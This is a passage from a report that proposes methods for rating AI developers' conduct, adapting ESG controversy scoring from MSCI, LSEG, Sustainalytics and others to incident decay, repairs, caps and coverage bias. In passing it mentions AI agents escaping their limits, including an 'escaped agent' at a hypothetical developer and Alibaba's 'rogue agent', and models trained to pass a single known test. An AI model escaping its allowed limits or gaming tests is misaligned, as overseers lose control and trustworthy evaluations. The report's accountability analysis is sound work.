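| Three or more cases on the same theme, none of them minor | The theme usually loses a point | No deduction |
| High-profile concluded cases | Could stay on the profile as a "historical concern" | No such status |

A severe case that nobody mentions again now stays on a company's profile for three years, down from five. Very severe cases can now also close if nobody mentions them again, which the earlier rules allowed only for moderate and severe cases.

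The deduction for repeated cases took only one point off the score for a theme such as product safety, and it made no difference if the theme already scored 0 or 1. Without the deduction, a company with four moderate product-safety cases gets the same score as a company with one.

Until June 2022, MSCI had a better test of repeated misconduct. It asked whether a controversy was "structural", meaning that poor culture or weak oversight had contributed to it, or came from misfortune or rogue employees. Signs of a structural problem included executive misconduct, a history of ignoring warnings, and similar incidents across several locations. A severe, ongoing case scored 1 if it was structural and 2 if it wasn't. MSCI then replaced this test with the distinction between direct and indirect roles. A measure of conduct should bring back the older test, because a developer can play a direct role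 in an accident that good management wouldn't have prevented.

In its change log, MSCI calls the October changes "minor" and gives no reason for them. In its policy on revising methodologies, MSCI (2026) promises to consult the market about all material changes, but that promise may not cover changes it labels minor.

In October 2025, MSCI (2025) announced that concluded and indirect controversies would count for less in its main ESG rating, a different product, from 2026. A presentation by MSCI (2026) lists this change under "financial materiality", alongside better alignment with financial outcomes. If MSCI shortened its timelines for the same reason, it did so for investors, and a rater who scores harm to the public doesn't have to do the same.

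### Do past incidents predict new ones?

Reducing an incident's weight slowly makes more sense if companies that have caused harm are likely to do so again. Simon Glossner of the University of Virginia's business school gives the example of BP, which had a long record of safety and environmental incidents before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Glossner's list for 2007 to 2009 includes an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, pipeline leaks in Alaska and attempts to manipulate the propane market.

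The refinery exploded in 2005, so its place on the list presumably reflects later news about the disaster. This is a common problem with incident data, because new coverage of an old offence can look like a new offence. BP is also an easy example to choose in hindsight, after the spill.

Glossner's statistical work is more convincing. LeCompte's *Poor Firm Management and Stock Returns* reports that it covered 2,848 American companies from 2007 to 2017 and compared the third that had the highest incident rates with the third that had the lowest. According to the abstract, reproduced in Quantpedia's *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* (2021), higher past incident rates predicted more incidents, weaker profits and lower shareholder returns. Advisor Perspectives' *Bad ESG News Predicts Poor Stock Performance* (2021) describes an earlier version, which found that high-risk companies had more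 incidents in the following year than low- or medium-risk companies.

The high-incident companies' shares underperformed by 3.5% a year in the United States and 2.5% in Europe, after adjusting for four standard factors that affect returns. Some of the underperformance came around later incidents, which suggests that investors hadn't expected them. In *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), Glossner attributes the slow reaction mainly to short-term investors who neglect companies' incident records, which should have made the later incidents less surprising.

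This evidence supports counting incidents for at least a year, but it can't show whether two years or five is right. It also comes from news reports, so some of the repetition may come from the press's steady attention to famous companies.

Professional investors seem to treat incidents as signs of deeper problems. Liang, Sun and Tham (2026), in *Incident-Driven ESG Engagement*, studied the private records of a large European asset manager and found that prominent incidents often prompted it to raise ESG concerns with companies, partly because the incidents revealed weaknesses investors hadn't known about. The manager also responded to incidents at a company's competitors. Similarly, if one AI developer's agent escapes, a rater could ask other developers what would stop theirs from escaping, without lowering their scores.

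Sustainalytics and RepRisk treat repeat offenders in opposite ways. Sustainalytics analysts usually archive an incident after three years without an update, but can keep it indefinitely if it belongs to an ongoing pattern of similar incidents (*Controversy Ratings Research*, 2025). RepRisk's index is less sensitive to companies with a long record of incidents. If past offenders are more likely to offend again, Sustainalytics has the better rule for a conduct score.

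### Fast or slow decay for AI developers

The best argument for fast decay is that developers replace their models every few months. A chatbot's bad advice from two years ago may have come from a model that nobody can use any more. Counting that advice at full weight could punish a developer for a problem it has solved, and would give the developer less reason to solve the next one.

This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because people can keep using their copies after the developer releases a better version. The argument also assumes that the new model lacks the old fault, which somebody has to test.

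A new model doesn't change who runs the company. Grok's praise for Hitler and its later sexualised images were different failures, but xAI decided what safeguards to apply in both cases. If OpenAI did reject its employees' advice to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, no improvement to ChatGPT would fix how the company handled that warning.

Fast decay also works poorly for broken promises. In Seoul, Mistral and Z.ai promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. By June 2026, LSEG's formula would have cut the weight of the missed deadline to about a third, although both companies were still breaking the promise.

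No single fixed period suits all of these cases. Two years is too long for a bug if the developer fixed it and an outsider tested the fix within a week, and too short for a management failure that nobody has addressed. The rater should start counting when the developer repairs the problem, not when the incident happens or the press loses interest.

### Starting the clock at the repair

ISS STOXX already tracks repairs in four steps: no measures announced, commitment expressed, measures initiated and credible measures adopted. The steps can affect the score. A verified failure that the company is repairing can score 7, for example, while a verified severe failure scores 9. (On this scale, higher is worse.)

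A rater of AI developers can use the same steps, but an incident's weight should start to decay only at the last one. If an announcement had been enough, the incident would have started to count less against xAI while its standalone Grok app was still making sexualised images.

For Sustainalytics, remediation includes action to manage, reverse or compensate for an impact. Compensation matters to victims, and a rater should record it, but it doesn't prevent the next incident. The developer also has to fix the cause, and the evidence that it has done so depends on what went wrong.

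| What failed | Evidence that should start the clock |
|---|---|
| A model's behaviour | An outsider tests the current model for the same fault and can't reproduce it |
| Computer security | An outside specialist confirms that the developer closed the hole, and the developer has told the people affected |
| A management decision | The developer publishes a new procedure, and an auditor, regulator or several employees with direct knowledge confirm that staff follow it |
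| A public promise | The developer does what it promised |

Outsiders should vary their tests of a model's behaviour, because a developer could train the model to pass a single known test. Retiring a model should count as a repair only if its successor passes these tests. This lets developers benefit from replacing models quickly when the new model is safer.

The full rule would work as follows:

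1. A documented case keeps its full weight until the rater has verified the repair.
2. The weight then falls to zero over 730 days, as in LSEG's formula. The clock starts on the day the developer supplied the evidence, so that a slow rater doesn't penalise it.
3. If the same failure happens again, the old case returns to full weight, because the repair didn't work.
4. If several cases have the same cause, none of them decays until the developer has fixed that cause.
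5. If a court or an independent investigation examines the facts and rejects the allegation, the rater removes the case from the score. A dismissal on procedural grounds isn't enough.

The fourth point replaces MSCI's old deduction for repeated cases and is more useful because it is based on causes instead of themes. Suppose Developer A's data leak came through a flaw that engineers had reported months earlier, and that managers also ignored a warning in its fraud case. MSCI would probably put the leak and the fraud under different themes, even though the same management failure led to both.

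We assume here that the three incidents have separate causes. Developer A fixed the flaw that caused the leak, told its users, and 150 days ago gave the rater an outside specialist's confirmation. It promised tighter limits on its agents, but nobody outside the company has tested them. It has replaced the chatbot involved in the user's death, but has not let anyone check how the new one handles conversations about suicide.

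| Incident | Weight under LSEG's formula | Weight if decay starts at the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Escaped agent | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| User's death | 0.26 | 1.00 |

To turn a weight into a score, the rater can multiply it by the points originally deducted for the case and subtract the result from 10. The death is a severe case that scores 1, a deduction of nine points, if the list of vulnerable groups includes people in a mental health crisis, as recommended earlier. Its score would already have recovered to 7.7 under LSEG's formula but is still 1 under the repair rule.

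Developer A gains more from repairing the fault early than from keeping quiet. If it shows today that its new chatbot has passed an outside test, its score rises to 5.5 in a year and 10 in two years. If it had done so 90 days after the lawsuit became public, its score would already be about 6.5.

This rule is harsh on developers that can't or won't provide evidence. An incident could count against a secretive company for years after it fixed the problem, and a small company might not be able to pay for an audit. The rater can help small companies by running simple tests itself, since anyone with access to a public chatbot can check for many of its faults cheaply. If a company refuses access to evidence that only it holds, the incident should keep its full weight, because otherwise the rater would be assuming a repair it hasn't verified.

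The rule also creates more work, because someone has to recheck every open case. Sustainalytics reassesses its material events at least once a year, even if there is no news. An AI rater has few enough cases to do the same, and should publish the date of the latest check beside each one.

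## Combining the conduct score with the policy score

After scoring every case, a rater combines a developer's case scores into one conduct score, then decides whether and how to combine that with the policy score. A poor choice at either step can make careful severity scoring ineffective, because a death that scores 1 out of 10 may barely change the number that readers see.

### MSCI takes the worst case

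MSCI sorts cases into 28 themes, such as child labour or privacy and data security. The lowest-scoring case sets the score for its theme, the lowest theme sets the score for its pillar (environmental, social or governance), and the lowest pillar sets the score for the company. In one of MSCI's examples, a company has a red-flag case about child labour and two yellow-flag cases about workplace safety, so the company gets a red flag.

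With the changes recommended in earlier sections, Developer A's data leak scores 6.8, its escaped agent 4 and the user's death 1. (The leak's score started at 6 and has risen since Developer A repaired the flaw.) Under MSCI's rule, Developer A's conduct score is therefore 1.

Averaging the cases instead of taking the worst one could let a new controversy improve a developer's score. Developer A's two more serious cases average 2.5, but adding the leak of customers' data raises the average to 3.9. Taking the worst case also gives the same result when one scandal is split into several cases, as does Sustainalytics's similar rule. This matters because MSCI may open separate cases for an oil spill's damage to wildlife and its harm to people nearby.

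The drawback is also the same. Further cases don't change the score unless they are worse than the first, so Developer A could have ten more escaped agents and keep its score of 1.

### LSEG counts incidents

LSEG counts incidents instead, and its scale runs the other way, from 0 for the best record to 5 for the worst. It sorts controversies into ten categories and adds up the time weights of the incidents in each one. It then converts the sum into a category score:

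category score = 5 × log(1 + sum of weights) ÷ log(1 + κ), with a maximum of 5

The constant κ (kappa) is the weighted number of incidents that produces the maximum score. The logarithm makes each additional incident count for less than the one before.

LSEG has no category for AI safety, so suppose a rater creates one and borrows the κ for public health, 3.43. Developer A's three incidents have weights of 0.75 for the leak, 0.92 for the agent and 0.26 for the death, which add up to 1.93. The category score is 5 × log(2.93) ÷ log(4.43), or about 3.6 out of 5.

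This formula ignores severity. One new incident scores 2.3 whether it is a small leak or a death, and four new leaks reach the maximum of 5. A developer with four leaks would therefore look far worse than one whose chatbot contributed to a death.

LSEG's method partly uses rarity in place of severity. LSEG derived each κ from the average number of incidents per company over two years, using 1,000 companies, so one incident counts for more in a category with few of them. A single new child-labour incident scores 4.5 in its category, while a new incident of anti-competitive behaviour scores only 1.2. Rarity is a poor guide to harm, even though this ordering looks sensible. If deaths involving chatbots became common and a rater updated κ to match, each death would count for less. LSEG partly avoids this problem by keeping its values fixed unless it detects significant deviations.

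LSEG then averages the ten categories with equal weights, and this is a bigger problem for a rater of AI developers. A company with trouble in only one category can't score more than 0.5 out of 5 before LSEG's correction for company size, even if it has a hundred incidents. Developer A's 3.6 becomes 0.36. A conglomerate with one new incident in each of the ten categories would score 2.5. The most serious problems of AI developers are likely to fall under one or two categories, and the average would hide them, though equal weights may suit a comparison of oil companies with banks.

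### One conduct score for an AI developer

A rater of AI developers can start from the worst case and charge a little for each of the others:

conduct score = score of the worst case − 0.5 for every other case that scores 4 or less, with a minimum of 0

Developer A's worst case scores 1, and its escaped agent, which scores 4, takes off 0.5, so its conduct score is 0.5 out of 10. The leak, which scores 6.8, takes nothing off. Seven moderate cases scoring 4 each would bring a developer down to 1, the score for one severe case, but no number of minor leaks could.

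The half point is a judgement, and another rater could defend a larger deduction. The deduction mainly needs to give a developer that already has a serious case some reason to prevent another. The repair rule from the last section doesn't provide that reason on its own, because MSCI's method would still count several cases at full weight as one.

### Two scores side by side

A rater can simply publish the conduct score next to the policy score. Developer A's policy score of 80 out of 100 converts to 4.0 out of 5, which readers would see beside its conduct score of 0.5 out of 10. They would be able to tell whether a developer has poor policies, poor conduct or both. These problems call for different responses from a regulator or a customer.

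This design hides nothing, but readers can ignore the conduct score, and Developer A would surely put its 4.0 in a press release and leave out the rest. A rater can check for this by searching news stories and company announcements for its ratings. If most of them mention only the policy score, the separation has failed. Printing both scores at the same size would help, as would requiring companies that use the rater's name to quote both.

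### Deducting points for conduct

LSEG's newer "Plus" rating subtracts part of the controversies score from the core score. The risk version also adjusts for the countries where a company operates. If we set that adjustment to zero, the formula is:

combined score = policy score − 0.476 × controversies score

Developer A's result is 4.0 − 0.476 × 3.6, or about 2.3, with AI safety as the only category. If its controversies score were instead averaged over ten categories, that score would be 0.36, and Developer A would lose only 0.17 points, for a result of about 3.8.

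Even the harsher calculation lets a company make up for bad conduct with good documents. The controversies score can't exceed 5, so the deduction can't exceed 2.4 points. A company with perfect policies and the worst possible conduct would still get 2.6, above the median core score of 2.34 that LSEG calculated for a sample of companies. A rater can detect this failure by checking whether any company with the worst conduct score ranks in the top half.

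The "complete" version of the rating also adds points for green revenue, up to 2.0 for a company that earns all its income from green products. A bonus of 2.0 would more than cancel Developer A's deduction of 1.7. If a rater of AI developers gave bonus points for something like funding outside research, a developer could likewise use a grant programme to offset the deduction for a death.

If a company's core score is below 2.34, LSEG shrinks the deduction for controversies, so a developer with weak policies loses less for the same incidents than one with strong policies. LSEG wants to keep scores between 0 and 5, and it argues that bad news about a company with an already low score adds little information.

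The deduction has to shrink for the lowest policy scores because the scale stops at 0. A developer with a policy score of 1.5 couldn't lose 1.7 points. But LSEG starts reducing the deduction well before the scale makes it necessary, and this would matter for AI because most developers' policies still score badly. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, the best of twelve companies got 34%, or 1.7 out of 5. If a rater applied LSEG's threshold to scores that low, all twelve would get a smaller deduction.

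### Percentages and thresholds

ISS STOXX cuts the part of the rating that a controversy concerns by 20% for a moderate case, 50% for a severe one and 80% for a very severe one. Its scale runs from 1 to 4, and the percentage applies to the points above 1, so a perfect 4.00 for a topic falls to 3.40, 2.50 or 1.60. If Developer A's whole policy score counted as one topic, the user's death, a severe case, would cut it from 4.0 to 2.0.

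The real effect is usually much smaller, because a rating contains about 100 indicators spread over many topics. If safety made up a tenth of Developer A's rating and every topic scored 4.0, a severe case would lower the total only to 3.8. ISS STOXX also uses milder reductions of 5, 10 and 20% for some broad topics, which gives a company a reason to argue about which topic a case belongs to. Readers can spot the problem when a very severe case appears and the overall grade does not change.

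MSCI's main ESG rating, which is separate from its controversy flags, also includes this kind of deduction. In an MSCI example, a consumer electronics company scores 9.0 for its privacy and data security practices and loses 1.3 for controversies, leaving 7.7. That score covers the company's management of one issue and is then combined with the scores for other issues.

One part of ISS STOXX's method is well worth copying: unlike RepRisk's index, it doesn't reward a company for having no controversies.

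Under the 2025 change described earlier, Morningstar Sustainalytics ignores events in its two lowest categories when calculating its main risk rating, but still shows them in the report investors receive. This stops small incidents from moving the rating and saves analysts from arguing about them.

For AI developers, the threshold could remove most of the useful evidence, because even a lawsuit over a death could be a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If all three of Developer A's incidents were in the bottom two categories, its rating wouldn't change.

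A threshold also makes a single decision matter more, because a company that persuades an analyst to move an event from category 3 to category 2 avoids the whole deduction. Clients can at least check whether a company's list of events grows while its rating stays the same. But companies can see how much each controversy affects their risk rating, according to Sustainalytics' *Information Center for Issuers*. An AI rater should publish that information for everyone.

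### The older LSEG average

LSEG still publishes an older combined score that it inherited from Refinitiv. LSEG (2026) gives every company a controversies score from 0 to 100, with 100 for a company that has none. If this is lower than the company's ESG score, the combined score is the average of the two. Otherwise the combined score equals the ESG score. (One passage in the document describes an average for every company with controversies, but the worked examples follow the narrower rule.)

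To apply this to Developer A, we can reverse its controversies score of 3.6 so that higher is better, which gives 1.4. The average of 4.0 and 1.4 is 2.7.

Oddly, the rule can spare companies with weak policies any penalty for controversies. In LSEG's examples, EMJ has an ESG score of 0.64 and a controversies score of 0.25, so its combined score drops to 0.44. LMN also has controversies, but its controversies score of 0.75 is higher than its ESG score of 0.42, so its combined score stays at 0.42. A developer with almost no safety policies could likewise have a string of incidents without lowering its combined score.

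A developer can also raise the average by improving its policy documents. Each extra policy point adds half a point to the combined score, even if the company's conduct stays the same.

The controversies score has another weakness for a small industry, because it ranks companies against others in the same industry group. If nine AI developers formed a group and all had incidents, the one with the second-worst record would score 17 out of 100, whether the industry had a bad year or a fairly quiet one. If every developer became more careless to the same degree, no score would change. A rater of AI developers should use fixed standards, as MSCI's case scores do.

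### How easily documents raise a score

Deductions and averages both assume that a better policy score means a better company. *Tilting the wrong firms* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2022) tested this for three large ratings, from Refinitiv, MSCI and FTSE. It found that companies with higher ratings had worse sustainable performance, because they had promised improvements that hadn't materialised up to 15 years later.

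*Do ESG Governance Ratings Reward Form over Substance* found that listed Korean companies got higher ESG ratings after setting up a committee to decide executives' pay, mainly because their governance scores rose. But pay didn't become any more closely linked to performance. An AI developer could probably get a similar benefit from a new safety committee with no power to delay a release.

Neither study tested AI developers, and some written commitments do change behaviour. Still, the results suggest checking how much any formula would raise a developer's score for better documents if its cases stayed the same.

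### Caps and overrides

A cap limits the combined score after a serious case, so better documents don't help until the developer deals with the case. MSCI (2026) applies a narrow version to its main rating. A company can't be rated AAA, the top grade, while it is directly involved in a very severe, ongoing controversy, though that rule alone would still allow an AA.

The table compares a stricter cap of 1.5 with the other designs. Each results column uses the same three incidents but a different policy score. The second shows what Developer A would gain from perfect documents, and the last shows a rival with weak ones.

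| Design | Policy score 4.0 | Policy score 5.0 | Policy score 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 4.0, with conduct beside it | 5.0, with conduct beside it | 1.5, with conduct beside it |
| LSEG's "Plus" deduction | 2.3 | 3.3 | Between 0 and 1.5 |
| LSEG's older average | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% reduction, as at ISS STOXX | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Cap of 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Developer A would gain a full point from better documents under LSEG's deduction, half a point under the average, and nothing under the cap. The best argument for a cap is that a developer has to fix the problem to get a better rating.

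The last column shows the cap's main weakness. The rival's policy score was already at the limit, so the cap doesn't lower it, and bad conduct at companies with bad policies stays hidden. The cap also hides differences among the companies it does limit, since a developer with good policies and one with perfect policies both get 1.5 in the first two columns.

Companies can also focus on avoiding the condition that triggers the cap. MSCI's rule for AAA ratings stops applying if the company's role changes from direct to indirect, or if analysts decide the case is no longer ongoing. An AI developer might argue that users were responsible, or settle part of a lawsuit just before the next update. A rater who sees many cases fall just short of the trigger should suspect the rule is shaping the judgements. With only nine developers, reading the reasoning for each borderline case makes more sense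 than looking for a statistical pattern.

### Committees without a formula

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers don't use a formula to combine conduct with policy. This lets them respond to facts that a preset table would not cover, but it is also why the same incident record in the earlier example could lower a grade by anywhere from 0.06 to 0.50 points.

Research on MSCI suggests another problem with committees. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes work by Florian Berg and three colleagues on monthly ratings from 2014 to 2022. An MSCI committee could review a rating in four situations:

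- a company was about to move up to AAA or down to CCC, the bottom grade;
- the rating was about to change by two or more grades;
- an analyst thought the model's result didn't fit the company;
- the data looked unreliable or incomplete.

Berg and colleagues reconstructed the scores that MSCI's published rules should have produced and compared them with the actual ratings. Unlike the reconstructed scores, the actual scores clustered just short of the thresholds where a letter grade would change. The researchers concluded that committees were holding ratings steady, possibly to save investors the cost of rearranging their portfolios. The committees' adjustments also followed a competing rater's scores. When that competitor later rewrote its old scores, MSCI's past adjustments matched the originals better than the revised ones.

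Suppressing the downgrades seems to have withheld useful information. When a downgrade went through, the company's shares fell by an average of 2.8% over the following year, but there was no such fall after a suppressed downgrade.

MSCI (2026) rejected these conclusions. It said that the researchers couldn't reproduce its scores accurately and had ignored a 2020 change of method, and that its analysts have no access to competitors' scores. It also published a chart of about 9,000 ratings that shows no clustering near the lines. MSCI's first objection is serious, because errors in the reconstruction could distort every comparison. The chart is less convincing, because it shows ratings from April 2026, not from 2014 to 2022. MSCI also says that it identified and addressed past patterns of this kind, which is close to admitting that they existed.

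One of the study's headline figures, according to MIT Sloan, is that only 24.3% of 129,702 committee reassessments changed a letter grade. That many reassessments would equal about 90% of the company-years in the data, which is implausibly many for a committee that acts in only four situations, so the total may include routine reviews. Even if it doesn't, a low rate of change wouldn't prove suppression, because most ratings may not have needed changing.

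A rater can keep grades stable by using a written buffer instead of a committee. Since 2026, MSCI has used a buffer of 0.1 points on either side of each line between grades, on a 10-point scale. A company that slips just below the line for AAA keeps its grade until its score leaves the buffer. MSCI estimates that this prevents about 5% of borderline changes. Anyone can check a written buffer, which isn't true of a committee's private decision. But using a buffer to delay the effect of a severe case on an AI developer's grade would be a mistake.

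Credit raters have a better procedure for expert judgement. According to *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012), a rating model proposes a grade for a borrower, and an expert or committee then accepts or rejects it. If they reject it, they have to record the proposed grade, the final grade and their reasons. The bank can then calculate an override rate, the share of ratings that its experts changed.

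Banks can also learn later whether a borrower repaid its loan. A rater of AI developers has no equally clear outcome to check against, so the record of overrides matters more. With only nine companies, one override is 11%, so readers would learn little from a percentage. The rater should publish every override in full. Readers will then notice if reviewers raise the scores of well-known developers three times and never lower one.

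### A default for AI developers

The default should be to publish the policy score and the conduct score side by side, and never to average them or subtract one from the other. Many readers will still want one number, if only to rank the companies. In that case the headline score should be the policy score, limited by a cap that moves with conduct:

cap = 1 + 0.4 × conduct score

The conduct score runs from 0 to 10, so the cap runs from 1 to 5. Developer A's conduct score of 0.5 gives a cap of 1.2, and its headline score falls from 4.0 to 1.2. A developer with no cases has a cap of 5, so its headline score is the same as its policy score.

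A moving cap has no single threshold for a developer to dispute. It also rewards repairs. If outsiders test Developer A's new chatbot today and find the fault gone, the death case will score 5.5 in a year. The escaped agent will then be the worst case, at 4, and the cap will rise to 2.6. If Developer A also lets outsiders confirm that its new limits on agents work, the agent case will rise to 7 and the cap to 3.2. Raising the score for its documents from 4.0 to 5.0 would add nothing in either situation.

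The simplest alternative is to put both scores on the same scale and take the lower one. Developer A would get 0.25. That rule is easier to explain and needs fewer arbitrary numbers, but it could push the scores of most large developers close to 0, because several already have documented or alleged cases involving deaths. The softer cap keeps their scores further apart. Setting the lowest cap at 1 is debatable, because it leaves a developer with good policy documents and terrible conduct ahead of one with hardly any policies.

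The rater should depart from this default in three situations.

1. **The cap hardly ever applies.** On a scale as strict as SaferAI's, where the best developer gets 1.7 out of 5, a cap that starts at 1 would affect almost nobody. The headline would be a policy score under another name. The rater should then publish only the two separate scores.
2. **A customer needs a yes or a no.** A public agency that is choosing a chatbot for schools may want to exclude any developer with an unrepaired severe case involving children. It should apply that rule directly to the cases and ignore the headline, since a combined score could hide the one fact it needs.
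3. **The formula gives a result that the evidence clearly contradicts.** Reviewers may then change the headline, but only by at least half a point. Smaller changes are too easy to use for nudging a favourite past a rival.

For the third situation, two reviewers should first write down their preferred scores separately. The rater should then publish the formula's result, the final score and the reasons together. The override should expire at the next update unless the reviewers justify it again. If the same reason comes up twice, the rater should change the formula for every developer instead of making another exception.

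Reasons that should never justify an override include the effect on a developer's share price or sales, other raters' grades and the wish to avoid an embarrassing change from last year. A new fact about a case shouldn't justify one either. Reviewers should add it to the case, where it can change the severity, the company's role or the evidence grade. For example, if they learn that Developer A's managers had seen a warning about the chatbot before the user died, they should document the warning and rescore the case. That would also correct the conduct score for readers who never look at the headline.

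## Correcting for press coverage and unequal disclosure

A developer with no cases gets a perfect conduct score of 10, whether it has behaved well or nobody has looked. How closely people look depends partly on where the company is based. Ralf Barkemeyer, Christophe Revelli and Anatole Douaud examined which companies appear in ESG controversy data. According to *Selection Bias in ESG Controversies as a Risk for Sustainable Investors*, a summary of their article by the French asset manager Mirova, companies with headquarters in English-speaking countries are five times more likely than average to be covered in a controversy, and companies from French-speaking countries are three times more likely.

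Barkemeyer and colleagues blame the raters for relying too heavily on a small part of the world's media. They consider controversy data somewhat reliable for large companies based in France, the United Kingdom or the United States, and unreliable for other companies. These ratios measure coverage, so they would also rise if English-speaking companies were larger, worked in riskier industries or behaved worse. But behaviour alone seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

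The bias probably varies between raters. LSEG takes its controversies mostly from Reuters, while RepRisk searches in 30 languages. Of the companies in RepRisk's data, 33% are headquartered in Asia and 24% in North America. Mirova notes that better software for collecting and translating text could change the results in the coming years.

### Size and visibility

In *Predicting ESG Controversies*, a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, Suomela (2024) tested which company characteristics predict controversies. The data came from Refinitiv and covered listed companies in 94 countries from 2002 onwards, with one observation per company per year and 76,077 in total. Suomela first estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of a controversy one or two years later, then used a second method that shrinks or discards weak predictors.

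Revenue and total assets, two measures of size, were the strongest predictors in the second test. Companies based in the United Kingdom had the most predicted controversies of any country, and the United States came fifth. Industries that sell to consumers also had more. Companies with higher ESG scores also had more controversies, possibly because companies that publish a lot about themselves attract more scrutiny.

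Earlier studies that Suomela reviews found similar patterns. Aouadi and Marsat, using data from 2002 to 2011, found that controversies were more likely at large, successful companies that analysts and journalists followed closely, especially in countries with a free press. Capelle-Blancard and Petit found that a company's shares fell further after bad news about an event in a country that shared the company's language. The victims' language may therefore matter as well as the head office's. If Developer A's chatbot gave dangerous advice to a teenager in Jakarta, an English-speaking rater would be less likely to hear about it than if the teenager lived in Chicago.

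The evidence on AI developers looks uneven in the same way. Much of the Future of Life Institute's evidence on major incidents at American companies came from lawsuits, but none of the events it listed for the three Chinese companies did. The institute learned about Alibaba's rogue agent from a paper by Alibaba's own researchers, about Z.ai's data collection from a state agency, and about DeepSeek's open database from outside security researchers. We can't determine from the list whether Chinese chatbots harmed fewer people or Chinese families had fewer ways to make the harm public.

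### Big companies may also do more harm

Suomela points out that larger operations offer more chances for something to go wrong, so not all of the link between size and controversies is bias. Volkswagen installed cheating software in some 11 million cars, and a small carmaker with the same software would have done less damage. A chatbot with 200 million users will also talk to more people in a mental health crisis than one with 2 million.

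For a rater who scores harm to others, part of a large developer's longer controversy record is accurate because the company did more harm. Subtracting everything that size can explain would also subtract the harm the company did because it was big. The company might even have grown big by releasing products before they were safe, and the correction would then excuse that decision.

Suomela argues that correcting in proportion to company size isn't enough, because large companies attract much more scrutiny from analysts, reporters and campaign groups. A company that doubled in size would then have more than twice as many recorded controversies, even if its conduct stayed the same. Controversy data can't show how much of the increase is bias, because the same news reports reflect both harm and attention. Raters would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the press.

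### How ESG raters correct for size

LSEG assumes that the link is bias. It takes each company's average controversy score, adds 1, and compares the logarithm of the result with the logarithm of the company's market value over the previous two years. The points roughly follow a straight line. LSEG then divides out whatever the line predicts, so that the adjusted scores no longer rise with size. The expected ratio between two companies is:

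ratio of expected scores = (ratio of market values)^0.212

| How much larger the company is | Expected score, relative to the smaller company |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 times | 2.65 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 times |

This is generous to large companies. Suppose a small company has only one new incident, in public health. Its average over LSEG's ten categories is 0.23, or 1.23 after LSEG adds 1. A company 100 times larger gets the same adjusted result if its starting figure is 2.65 times as high, or about 3.3. It could reach that with one new incident in each of nine categories, including child labour and human rights. Before scaling and capping the scores, LSEG would then treat nine kinds of alleged misconduct at the large company like one at the small company.

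Anyone copying this method should use only the ratio and refit the other constants. LSEG says that companies with no controversies score zero, but its published constants, taken literally, give them a different score.

RepRisk adjusts for unequal scrutiny in its UNGC Violator Flag, which marks companies at risk of breaching the UN Global Compact's principles. A red flag means a high risk and a yellow flag means a potential one. RepRisk sets a higher threshold for a red flag for companies under close scrutiny, mainly large multinationals, to compensate for having less information on small companies. Its overview of the method doesn't include how much higher the threshold is, so outsiders can't check whether the adjustment is fair.

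RepRisk also gives incidents less weight in this product if they appeared in less influential sources. This works against the adjustment, because raters already tend to miss incidents that only the provincial press covers. If a factory poisons a river, for example, the incident counts for less when only a provincial newspaper reports it than when a global one does.

LSEG's older combined score uses "severity weights", which, despite their name, are meant to adjust for company size, because large companies attract more media attention. The weights depend on size classes, so a company's score can change when its share price moves it into another class, even if it has done nothing new. Most frontier AI developers would probably be in the top class, in which case the weights would not distinguish between them.

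### Why nine developers are too few

LSEG can fit its line to a large set of companies, but a rater of AI developers has only about nine. With so few, the correlation between size and incidents has to reach about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and one unusual company can change the line's slope. If OpenAI had a bad year, the line would become steeper, and the correction would attribute some of OpenAI's extra incidents to its size.

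Market value is also a poor measure of size here. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and Alibaba Cloud belong to groups that earn much of their money from advertising or online shopping, so a good year for advertising could raise Meta's market value and make its chatbots look safer. Some other developers are private, and their valuations come from the latest funding round, which may be months old. Investors may also have agreed to those valuations for reasons unrelated to how many people use the product.

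The main problem, which more data wouldn't solve, is that the developers with the most users also tend to have the most press coverage and the most opportunities to cause harm. A statistical model can separate these causes only if some developers have many users and little coverage, or the reverse. The Chinese developers differ from the American ones in too many other ways, including their courts and newspapers, to provide that contrast.

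A rater should therefore leave the conduct score uncorrected for size and deal with the causes of the bias directly.

### Incidents per unit of use

The simplest way to allow for the number of users is to divide the number of cases by it. Suppose 200 million people use Developer A's chatbot and 20 million use a rival's, and each company has one documented case of a user's death. Developer A has 0.5 documented deaths per 100 million users, and the rival has 5.

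The rival looks ten times more dangerous, but the difference could easily be chance. If the two chatbots were equally dangerous per user and two deaths occurred in total, there would be about a 17% chance that the smaller chatbot had at least one of them. Rates this uncertain shouldn't change a score, but reporting them can keep readers from concluding that Developer A and its rival are equally safe because each has one case.

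The unit used for a rate should fit the harm, such as users or conversations for chatbot cases and runs for cases in which an agent breaks into something. Some cases don't suit a rate at all. Developer A's single decision to ignore the warning about fraudsters doesn't become more excusable when more people sign up. The same is true of a leak of data the company could have protected, or a broken promise to publish a safety framework.

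A rater also needs usage figures. Developers choose which ones to publish, and a company can switch from reporting weekly users to monthly users when the larger number makes it look better. Nobody knows the figure for open-weight models, since people run their own copies. I would publish a usage-adjusted rate beside the conduct score only where developers report the same unit for the same period, and I would name the companies that refuse to do so.

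Enforcement figures need similar care. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned for breaking its usage policy. A rise in bans might mean that misuse has increased, that detection has improved, or that the company has grown.

### Equal search effort

The intake rule above requires the same search terms and dates for every developer. A rater should also fix the number of research hours in advance, for example ten per developer per quarter in English and ten in the main language of the developer's home country. Otherwise, researchers tend to follow the interesting leads, most of which concern famous companies. For American developers, the second ten hours could go to another language in which the product has many users, such as Hindi, Spanish or Portuguese.

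Researchers should read the original reports, not only machine-translated headlines, because people describe chatbots, lawsuits and suicides differently in each language. They should log the hours they spent, the sources they searched and the number of relevant documents they found, so that readers can tell a ten-hour search that found nothing from no search at all.

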